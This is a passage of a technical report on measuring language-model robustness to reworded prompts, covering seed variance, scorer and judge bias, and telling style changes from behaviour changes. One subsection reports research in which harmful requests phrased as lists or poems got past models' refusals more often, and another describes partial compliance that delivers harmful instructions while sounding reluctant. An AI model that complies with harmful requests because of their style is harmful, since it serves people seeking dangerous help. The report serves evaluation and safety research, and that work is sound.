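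The drop in accuracy from clean to reworded prompts can vary less between training runs than accuracy itself, because a lucky run may raise both scores. But when clean scores barely vary, the drop varies almost as much as the score on changed inputs. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model from six seeds. The six models' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on recordings like those in the training data, but differed by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection. The model that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the varied ones. Stable clean scores therefore do not guarantee a stable drop, although rewording a text prompt is a much milder change than moving to new speakers and microphones.

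When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged one test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the ordinary confidence interval for a measure of unequal accuracy between accents became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between training seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* explains that randomness in individual answers averages out over many questions, whereas a training seed changes the model that answers all of them, so its effects on different questions are related.

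A single run can therefore reverse the result. In *Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, one training objective had 12% lower error than the standard one at the first seed but produced the worst of 24 runs at the next. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used two different rewards to train a model to decide when to join a conversation. The scores were 0.520 and 0.549, which they treated as indistinguishable because of the variation between repeated runs with one of the rewards.

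Large effects need fewer seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026) compared two forms of reinforcement learning with three seeds each. The new form led by 20.8 points on familiar tasks and 5.0 on unfamiliar ones, and each of its runs beat every run of the other. If the two forms were equally good, this would still happen by chance in one experiment in 20, but a 20.8-point lead is convincing when the spread in the baseline is about 1 point. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning five times and found little variation compared with the effects it studied, typically 30 to 60 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed for a measurement of speed but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy.

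### New answers from the same model

Researchers also use "seed" for the random numbers that a finished model uses to choose its words. Changing this seed produces new answers from the same model, but does not show how retraining would change the results. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied this variation by running nine models with about 1.5 or 7 billion weights 20 times on each of three mathematics benchmarks. AIME'24 has only 30 problems and AMC'23 has only 40, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points, respectively.

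They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15 is probably the difference between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation for independent answers to 30 problems cannot exceed about 9 points, and no standard deviation in their main results does. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

They also compared three prompt formats: a mathematics instruction inside the model's chat template (the markers that show where the user's message begins and ends), the template alone, and the bare question. Models did best with both the instruction and the template, and those trained to follow instructions lost accuracy without the template. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers shifted them by up to 8 points.

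The team then retested published models under standard conditions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of ten runs for four of them. The last three are versions of the first with additional reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

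The original report on the Open-RS models gave gains of 10% to 15%, which disappeared here. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both sets of problems. STILL-3 gained 6 points on AIME'24, which looks significant at 2.6 times the standard error calculated from the ten runs, but it gained only 1.7 points on the following year's problems. Repeating an evaluation averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it does not correct for a set of 30 problems that happens to favor the model, or for developers having tuned the model to those problems.

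The conclusion that reinforcement learning does little for small models is based on models from early 2025. *MLToolBench* shows that reinforcement learning can produce large gains that survive retraining. Scores on small benchmarks are still noisy, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* confirmed later in 2025 that randomness in the answers typically causes more error than the choice of questions when similar models are compared. Prompt wording mattered less in a later test by Messing, where average accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not retrain the models, so their error bars leave out the variation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured.

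### Pairing the arms and counting independent questions

Testers can reduce the error without collecting more data by giving both arms the same questions in the same wordings and subtracting one arm's score from the other's on each question. A hard question then lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 points without this pairing to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

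Training runs can be paired too. Sellam and colleagues recommend starting both arms from the same pre-trained model wherever possible, and repeating this with several pre-trained models. If the drops in the two arms of a pair have correlation r, the seed term falls to 2a²(1 − r)/S. To estimate the error, they use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test questions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. This works poorly with three seeds, because they allow only ten different resamples.

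The sample size should be the number of independent questions, and paraphrases of the same question are not independent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning had made models more self-interested, using 30 questions with six paraphrases each. A model that gives a selfish answer to one paraphrase will probably give one to the others, so Kaplan resampled whole questions with all their paraphrases. The similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three, and at that maximum 180 prompts give only as much information as about 60 independent ones.

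The same applies to questions built from a common pattern. ProtectionBench has 285 prompts, but Li and colleagues wrote only 34 scenarios and produced the other prompts by substitution, such as replacing one animal with another. They treat the scenario as the independent unit. With c = 60, the question term contributes 3.6 points of error if all 285 prompts are independent and 10.3 points if prompts from the same scenario always give the same result. The actual error is somewhere between these values, and resampling whole scenarios estimates it without assuming how similar the prompts are.

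### Many comparisons and extreme scores

A developer who tests a useless method on 20 independent benchmarks, at the 5% level each time, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Holm's correction guards against this by comparing the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no effect) with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison the user ran, including any the user might have preferred not to report.

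Selection also exaggerates effects that are real. In a preliminary test of seven dispositions, Kaplan found that fine-tuning on harmful medical advice had reduced unselfish answers by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for this disposition and one other because they had shown the clearest changes. On the new questions, the reduction was 12 points.

Picking out the best and worst scores also selects for chance error. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time under each of 12 templates, and testers try each template on a different sample of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4 points. On average, the worst score will be about 6.5 points below 80% and the best about 6.5 points above, a spread of 13 points even though wording has no effect. Using the same questions for every template reduces this error but does not remove it. It is safer to find the worst template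 on half of the questions and report its score on the other half.

Developers can also easily manipulate the best score by trying several prompts and publishing the most favourable result. Messing estimates that evaluations designed to average out the main sources of error would reduce the scope for this by about 43%.

### When a test finds no significant drop

The smaller a test is, the more easily it can miss a real drop in accuracy after rewording, yet developers sometimes call a model robust because the drop was not significant. Suppose a model answers 78 of 100 questions correctly in their original wording and 72 after rewording, because 13 answers became wrong and 7 became right. The drop of 6 points has a standard error of 4.4, so it is not significant. But its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 14.7, so the data are also compatible with a drop of almost 15 points.

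A related mistake is to treat a significant drop in the baseline's score and a non-significant drop in the trained model's as evidence of a gain, without testing the difference between the two drops. If the baseline lost 9 points and the trained model 5, each with an independent standard error of 4 points, only the baseline's drop is significant. But the 4-point difference between the drops has a standard error of 5.7 points and could easily be chance.

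To show that a drop is negligible, the developer must first set an equivalence margin, the smallest drop that would matter. If the margin is 2 points, the 90% interval for the drop must lie entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because the test checks each side separately at the 5% level. In the example above, rewording changed the mark on a fifth of the questions. With that much variation, the developer would need at least 1,350 questions to pass the test, even if the measured drop were exactly zero. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) applies similar logic to claims that a method has no effect, reporting the largest improvement that each 95% interval still allows.

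The developer must choose the margin before seeing the results, or it can be set just wide enough to fit them. Kaplan uses ±5 points as a reference and acknowledges that it was not fixed before the measurements. Some of the tests could not rule out a change that large, and for those Kaplan reports only that they detected no change. One model, fine-tuned on data in which 75% of the medical advice was harmful, stayed within ±3 points of a matched baseline trained on correct advice, but only when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave unselfish answers 30 points less often than the baseline.

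## Scoring methods that create or hide an effect

Adding training runs, wordings and questions reduces chance error, but it can't correct a scorer that keeps making the same mistake. If that mistake is more common for the baseline than for the trained model, or under some wordings than others, the trained model can appear more robust even when both models' answers are equally stable.

### Two correct answers and one mark

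*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. When asked for a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B and a version further trained with reinforcement learning both correctly chose option B, but they ended their responses differently.

| End of the response | Rule that reads only the answer box | Rule that reads the box or the text |
|---|---|---|
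| "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." | Wrong | Right |
| "Anna's average speed is", then B in a box | Right | Right |

The box is a formatting command that marks a final answer, and models trained on mathematics use it often. Suppose two models both answer 80% of questions correctly, whatever the wording. The clean prompts ask for a boxed letter, and both models box every answer. The reworded prompts ask less explicitly, so the baseline gives a fifth of its correct answers without a box, while the trained model still boxes everything. A scoring rule that reads only the box gives the baseline 80% on the clean prompts and 64% on the reworded ones, and gives the trained model 80% on both. The method appears to improve robustness by 16 points, but it changed only the formatting, not the answers. Consistent boxing is still useful if other software reads the box.

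Lyu measured how much of an accuracy gain can come from this. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the box-only rule gave the reinforcement learning a gain of 30.6 points, and a rule that accepts either form gave it 9.8 points on the same responses. Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights and three multiple-choice benchmarks, rules copied from public code gave an average gain of 22.5 points and Lyu's tolerant rule gave 4.0. Format therefore accounted for

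(22.5 − 4.0) / 22.5 = 82%

of the gain. When language models read the full responses instead, the share was 77%. Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some of the rules to benchmarks their developers do not use them for, so the 82% does not carry over to published results. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, almost none of the gain came from format.

The same check reduced another gain in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), which tested methods that improve a model's instructions instead of its weights. One method gained 6.1 points under the original scoring, but only 1.5 after a second model extracted answers from the responses marked as failures. Training can also improve both format and answers. In *WildSci* (2026), the scorer could read about 95% of responses within 20 training steps, and accuracy kept rising after that.

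A rigid scoring rule can also hide an effect. Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, fine-tuned three small models to follow written procedures, then tested them with and without a procedure in the prompt. For most tasks, the scoring rule searched for a line starting with "ANSWER". When Claude Opus 4.7 marked the same responses, scores rose by 6.5 to 8.5 points without a procedure and by 9.0 to 12.0 points with one. The increase was larger with a procedure because models that followed one more often stated their conclusion in running prose. The rule had therefore understated the benefit of the procedure by 2.0 to 4.5 points.

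### How much sensitivity disappears under a model judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether scoring faults explain much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies had reported. They tested four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, most of them paraphrases written by GPT-4o. In one multiple-choice template, the options are labelled A to D and the model is told to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". In another, the options are numbered 1 to 4 and the prompt ends with "Response:".

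They scored the results in two ways. The older way depended on the benchmark:

- For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, it compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, without reading a written answer. The team did this only for the open models.
- For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, it counted the words that the response shared with the reference answer. "Fifty years" scores only half marks against "50 years".
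- For MATH, a rule extracted the final answer and used algebra software to check whether it was equivalent to the reference.
- SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no such rule.

The newer scoring method gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the response, and had it judge whether the response matched the reference answer.

On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 0.28 with probability scoring and 0.005 with the judge. Its lowest accuracy with probability scoring was 0.25, the chance level for four options, while its average with the judge was 0.90. This is probably because a model about to write "I have chosen option B" gives a low probability to every bare option straight after the prompt, so comparing those probabilities is a poor way to identify its answer.

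The table shows how closely the templates agreed on the models' ranking, where 1 means they all gave the same order. The last column comes from human marking of one model per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, older scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
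| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, the rule did as well as the judge, so a well-built rule can be enough. But the MATH prompts included worked examples, which show a model how to present its answer, and their templates varied less than the multiple-choice ones.

To check the judge, three students marked the responses to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, for a total of 10,800 marks. The kappa between their majority verdicts and the judge's was 0.92 overall (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). It was 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed less with each other. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge barely changed the results, except those for Gemini 2.0 Flash itself. Its standard deviation across templates was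 2.0 points when it judged itself and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged it, so a judge can also make a model look more sensitive to the template.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. Their human marks support this for average accuracy but not for individual questions. Across the 12 templates, the mark changed at least once for 27% of the questions overall and for almost half of those on GPQA Diamond. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy had a standard deviation of half a point across templates, but the mark changed for 14% of the questions.

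### Scorers, perturbations and models

Later studies still find sensitivity. In one by Romanou and colleagues, typing errors and padding lowered scores by several points. The difference from earlier results could come from the scorers, the perturbations or the models.

The choice of models explains little of the difference between the two studies. Both include Llama-3.1-8B, and using the judge also reduced variation for the two older models that Hua and colleagues tested. For Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02.

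The perturbations explain more of the difference between the two studies' results. Hua and colleagues changed the text around each question and the labels on the options but left the question intact, while Romanou and colleagues altered the questions. The studies mostly agree on paraphrases, where they are most alike, because paraphrasing had little effect on most of the models Romanou and colleagues tested.

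The scoring method matters mainly for weaker models. Romanou and colleagues told models to put the chosen letter in an answer tag and scored only the contents of that tag. When the prompts included worked examples and quotation marks as padding, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%. Guessing would give over 20%, so many of its responses probably contained no extractable answer. Extraction failures can't explain every effect, however. When they compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning, they excluded questions where extraction failed, and word-level edits still lowered accuracy. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which gave models personas before multiple-choice questions, also counted the unreadable responses and found too few to account for the instability.

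Rigid scoring therefore exaggerated the effect of templates on average accuracy, but typing errors and flips on individual questions remain real problems. A developer can cite Hua and colleagues as evidence of a model's robustness only for average accuracy under changes of template.

### Judges that reward style

A model judge can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, but it may also reward the form. The risk is greatest when the judge compares two responses without a reference answer. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested four judges in this setting, collecting an overall verdict and separate scores for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models under test, the correlation with the overall score averaged 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. Because the same judges gave all the scores,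 a good general impression may have raised several at once.

Their second experiment avoids this problem. They altered the best-scoring model's responses and measured how much its score fell. Changing one important fact in each response lowered the score by 13%, compressing the text lowered it by 63%, and using a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

Those judges are now old, but newer ones still prefer formatted responses. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers markdown minus the share in which it prefers prose.

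| Judge | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

In a small human comparison on 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Soumik found that judges had almost no preference for the response shown first, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that this bias has nearly vanished from the newest judges. The evidence on length bias is contradictory. The same paper found it in all five of its 2026 language-model judges, whereas *Reliability without Validity* (2026), using a different test, measured almost none in 21 judges. Judges can also be sensitive to how their instructions are worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response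 under two equivalent instructions on only eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on only seven.

A judge's stylistic preference can create an apparent robustness gain, much as a rigid scoring rule can. Suppose the baseline answers a carefully written prompt in markdown and a casual one in plain prose, while the trained model uses markdown for both. A judge that favours markdown will score the baseline lower on the casual prompt, even if the baseline gives the same advice in both answers.

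### One set of answers, several scorers

Researchers can check whether a gain survives a change of scorer by rescoring saved responses, without new training. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning with GRPO. The training runs used five kinds of reward, and the same five methods then served as scorers. Three compared answers with a reference or ran tests, and two used Qwen models as judges, one strong (72 billion parameters) and one weak (7 billion). Each model tested wrote 32 answers per problem, and a problem counted as solved if the scorer accepted at least one.

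On mathematics, every trained model gained 28 to 33 points under all five scorers. The choice of scorer changed any one model's estimated gain by at most 1.1 points.

For programming, Fetanat withheld the results based on running the code after finding four faults in the testing program, including that it never ran the tests for one benchmark. All four faults could only pass programs that should have failed. Without those results, the programming comparison had only the two judges and three models trained on judges' rewards.

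| Model | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.96% | 95.49% |
| Trained on strong judge's rewards, seed 1 | +0.71 points | +0.48 points |
| Trained on strong judge's rewards, seed 2 | +0.71 points | +1.43 points |
| Trained on weak judge's rewards | +0.24 points | +0.71 points |

These gains amount to between one and six of the 421 problems. The judges had already accepted so much of the original model's code that scores could rise by at most 4 or 4.5 points. The judges also disagreed on how the trained models ranked. Fetanat did not save the verdicts on individual problems, so nobody can calculate how uncertain the gains are, and the study leaves the effect on programming unresolved.

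Fetanat had earlier argued that the small effect was real because two training seeds changed the results on many of the same problems. The argument assumed that chance would spread the changes evenly over all problems, and Fetanat withdrew it because chance mostly changes the results on borderline problems. Suppose 20 of the 421 problems are borderline, with a 50% chance of being solved, and results on the rest never change. Two fresh sets of answers from the untrained model would each differ from its first set on about 10 problems, and about 5 problems would change in both. An even spread predicts an overlap of 10 × 10 / 421 ≈ 0.24 problems, so even without training the overlap would be about 20 times larger than predicted.

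A problem is either solved or unsolved, so two runs that both differ from the original result on a problem must agree with each other. The earlier argument also mistakenly counted this agreement between the two seeds as evidence. The same errors could arise in a paraphrase test if a developer pointed out that two seeds had stabilised the same questions. A fair test would compare that overlap with the overlap between repeated runs of the baseline.

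Running the code can also give misleading scores. The prompts for MBPP, one of the two programming benchmarks, did not include the function name that its tests call. In a separate run with 128 attempts per problem, adding the name raised the untrained model's score from 12.5% to 79.4%. Most of the original failures were programs that used a different name.

### Checking the scorer in each arm

A scorer can hide a large difference between arms even when its error rates are similar in all of them. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, generated new answers from the original model and two of the trained models. About two thirds of the trained models' programs had syntax errors, such as an extra bracket, that stopped Python from running them, compared with less than 1% in the earlier run. The cause is unknown. The strong judge's score for the model trained on that judge's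 rewards still fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%.

| Model | Programs that cannot run | Judge's single-attempt score lost when these count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 0.2 points |
| Trained on test results | 63.0% | 37.4 points |
| Trained on strong judge's rewards | 66.9% | 40.5 points |

The judge accepted a similar share of the broken programs in every arm, from 48% to 61% (the last column divided by the one before it, using unrounded figures). This had little effect on the original model's score because that model rarely wrote broken programs. Checking the judge only on the original model's answers would therefore have missed the problem.

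The effect of scoring errors on a robustness gain can be calculated. If A is the true share of correct responses, m the share of correct responses that the scorer rejects, and f the share of wrong responses that it accepts, the measured score is

M = A(1 − m) + (1 − A)f = f + (1 − m − f)A.

If the scorer's error rates, m and f, are the same in both arms and under both wordings, they shrink a gain but cannot create one. The standalone f term cancels when scores are subtracted, so the measured gain is (1 − m − f) times the true gain. With m = 5% and f = 15%, a true gain of 4 points is measured as 3.2.

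A scorer whose error rate differs between groups of responses can create an apparent robustness gain. Suppose both models are right 80% of the time under every wording, and the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. It rejects 10% of the baseline's correct responses to reworded prompts, but only 5% of correct responses in the other three groups. The baseline then scores 76% on clean prompts and 72% on reworded ones, while the trained model scores 76% on both. This difference in scoring is enough to produce the 4-point gain in the report's running example.

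Such differences do occur. Yin's automatic judge was far too lenient towards the placebo model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing the judge's set-up moved the results by 25.0 points for DeepSeek V3 but only 2.1 for GPT-4.1.

Developers should grade all arms with at least two scorers that are likely to make different mistakes, such as a tolerant rule and a model judge with a reference answer. Two judges from the same family, like Fetanat's, may share a weakness. Developers should also report both the baseline's score and the gain under each scorer, since a baseline near 100% leaves little room for improvement.

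Human graders who don't know which arm a response came from should then mark a random sample from each arm under each kind of wording, so that the developer can estimate m and f separately for all four groups. Reading only the responses on which the scorers disagree takes less work, but it misses errors that the scorers share. Detecting a rise in m from 5% to 10% with 80% power requires about 430 correct responses in each of the two groups being compared.

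If the error rates differ, the developer can correct each score with

A = (M − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the answer-box example, the baseline's measured score on reworded prompts was 64%, with m = 20% and f = 0. The corrected score is 0.64 / 0.80 = 80%, the same as on clean prompts, so the 16-point gain disappears.

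## Telling a change of style from a change of behaviour

Researchers often call a gain "stylistic" when it comes from a scorer that prefers certain formatting. They also use the word for two other effects, which can occur even if the scorer makes no mistakes.

| What happens | Example | Has the model's behaviour changed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model reacts to the style of the prompt | It refuses a harmful request in plain words but grants it when the user asks for a list | Yes |
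| The response changes only in form | It gives the same medical advice in one sentence instead of four bullet points | No |
| The scorer reacts to form | It gives the bullet points a higher mark | No |

"Stylistic" describes the cause of the change in the first row and the effect in the second. A stylistic cause can have a serious effect, so a developer who confuses the two uses may dismiss a safety failure as a matter of style.

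### Prompts whose style changes the response

The tone of a question has had little effect on accuracy in the models tested so far, all of them now old. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very polite with very rude prompts on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In one comparison in *Mind Your Tone* (2026), the rudest prompts scored 76.47% and the politest 75.82%.

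Style matters more when a model must decide whether to help at all. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and removed the words that set the form of the response, such as a request for a list. Attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, was higher with those words than without them in 32 of 36 models. In a smaller test with 50 requests and six added styles, the average increase ranged from 1.5 to 28.7 percentage points, depending on the style.

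Some of this difference may come from how clear the request is. The removed words often include the verb that makes the text a request, so the remaining fragment may not show what the user wants. Adding a style to a fragment, as in the smaller test, also makes the request clearer.

A training experiment by Xiao and colleagues avoids this problem because it tests every trained model on the same prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, phrased as requests for lists, as requests for poems or in a mixture of styles, and averaged three runs of each experiment. Attack success rose whatever the training style, but it rose most when the harmful requests had the same style as the training data. Mixing in instructions without a set style reduced the effect. Harmful requests for a list still succeeded more often even when their wording differed from that of the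 training prompts, so the model had not merely learned to react to particular words. The effect was much smaller for requests that shared the training prompts' opening words but not their style.

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy, SafeStyle, which adds 50 refusal examples to the training data and phrases the refused requests in the same style as the rest. The table shows how attack success changed, in percentage points, after training on 10,000 harmless instructions in each of four styles. The test requests had the same style as the training data.

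| Style | No refusal examples | Refusal examples in mixed styles | Refusal examples in the matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |

The last two columns show that the style of the refusal examples made almost no difference for lists but an 18-point difference for poems. It also mattered little on Dolly-15K, a public dataset with varied instructions, where attack success fell by 3.7 points with ordinary refusal examples and by 4.5 with matching ones. SafeStyle is therefore most useful when the training data has one narrow style. A developer who fine-tunes a model on such data should test its refusals in that style as well as in plain wording, because testing in plain wording alone could miss most of the damage.

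### A warning lost in a shorter answer

Style and behaviour are harder to tell apart when the response changes. One practical approach is to ask what a reader would do after reading each version. Two responses differ only in style if they lead the reader to the same decision for the same reasons. If one leaves out advice the reader needed, the behaviour has changed, even if the developer only wanted shorter answers.

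In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the same account of a physical injury after a quarrel, either typed into a chat app or spoken to a voice app. They collected 30 responses in each condition and counted how many told the user to seek medical care.

| Model | Median length, text | Median length, voice | Advised medical care, text | Advised medical care, voice |
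|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 217 words | 76 words | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemini | 404 words | 44 words | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT | 118 words | 113 words | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Grok | 388 words | 42 words | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Lee and colleagues consider two explanations for the missing advice. On the "budget" account, a short response has no room for it. On the "policy" account, the model leaves it out even when there is room. They argue that length can't be the whole explanation because GPT's text and voice responses have nearly the same median length. But GPT's voice responses without the advice had a median of 26 words, while its shortest text response had 95.

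The Gemini results are better evidence for the policy account. When the researchers sent the recordings directly to Gemini instead of through the app, it advised medical care in all 30 responses, which were only 25 to 54 words long. The voice app's responses that omitted this advice had a median of 34 words, so most probably had room for it. However, the app used a different version of Gemini, which could also explain the difference. The test also ended after one response, so it can't show whether the models would have given the advice later in the conversation.

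Under either explanation, some users did not get the advice to see a doctor, so this is a change of behaviour. Allowing longer responses would help only if lack of room was the cause.

The loss of a standard disclaimer is less clear-cut. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Dropping a statement that the model is not a doctor may change little for someone with a head injury, since that statement doesn't tell them to have the injury examined, but dropping the advice to have it examined could change a great deal.

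### Polite compliance and refusals without an apology

A response can sound like a refusal and still provide what the user asked for. It can also sound helpful and provide nothing.

| | Sounds like a refusal | Sounds helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Provides what the user asked for | "I really shouldn't", followed by full instructions | Ordinary compliance |
| Does not provide it | Ordinary refusal | Friendly general remarks without the instructions |

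If training makes a model give instructions reluctantly where it used to refuse, its behaviour has changed even though it still sounds reluctant. If the model instead replies with friendly general remarks, only its style has changed, because it still withholds the instructions. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) calls such remarks partial compliance and says they create an "illusion of compliance".

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate behaviour from style by first marking whether a response delivers what the user requested, regardless of whether it is worded as compliance or refusal. They then mark the reasons and wording of the refusals. They gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which complied fully 17% of the time, partly 4% and not at all 77%. Safety filters blocked most of the rest.

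Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. A scorer that recognised refusals by the word "sorry" would miss nearly all of the newer models' refusals, so they would wrongly appear to have almost stopped refusing. The same mistake can affect a comparison between a trained model and its baseline if the training removes apologies.

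Judging what the response delivers is more reliable, but imperfect. When Li, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a judge, its verdicts on compliance matched the human verdicts in 95 of 100 cases, but its verdicts on whether a refusal included a useful alternative matched in only 83% of cases. The second judgement is harder because a safe alternative can look like a partial answer to the harmful request.

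### Hedges that help a reader decide

Words such as "might" and "probably" can be more than a matter of style, because readers can use them to decide which answers to check. They are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether they appear in the wrong answers. Suppose two models each give 100 answers, get 30 wrong, and hedge 30. The first hedges exactly the 30 wrong answers. The second hedges at random, which covers about 9 wrong answers and 21 right ones. Both models have the same number of hedges, but only the first model's hedges help readers find the errors.

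In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people read recorded conversations in which a human told an AI system which puzzle piece to place, then judge whether it had chosen the right one. When participants saw only the system's usual message, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and, for wrong placements, a hedge. With these changes, participants accepted only 36% of wrong placements but still 74% of right ones.

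The researchers knew which placements were wrong, but a deployed model would not have that information. When they added the same hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, participants became more cautious without making better decisions. Messages in the two hedged conditions were both about 38 words long, so the benefit came from where the hedges appeared. Testers should therefore compare how often a model hedges right and wrong answers, under each wording of the question, to find out whether a training method has made it more candid about uncertainty.

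Tone can also affect how carefully people read without changing their decisions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's moral judgement and its reasoning. They varied whether the judgement was correct and whether the reasoning contained an error, and independently gave the reasoning a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one reduced the odds that readers reported an error in the reasoning by about 39%, but it barely affected how much they agreed with the judgement or trusted the model. Testers therefore have to choose which outcome matters before they see the results, because a change of tone that doesn't affect readers' decisions may still make them worse at catching errors.

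### Training on the same answers in another form

Training aimed only at form can change behaviour. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the responses in a set of real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. Fine-tuning five models on the rewritten responses raised their error rates on factual and medical questions by 7.43 percentage points on average. The team also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations. The resulting models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase in errors after warmth training.

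In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B on rewritten responses to change its style. Before training, its answers to Korean prompts were typically long lists of about 1,480 characters. Training cut the median to between 74 and 152 characters, depending on the seed, and almost eliminated bullet points. Han then measured two behaviours that the training did not target: answering social questions without enough evidence, and giving warnings about investments.

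The social questions came from KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of social bias. An ambiguous question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which of them is bad with technology, without giving any evidence. The correct response is to say that the answer is unknown. The starting model named someone in response to 18.59% of the 8,139 ambiguous questions.

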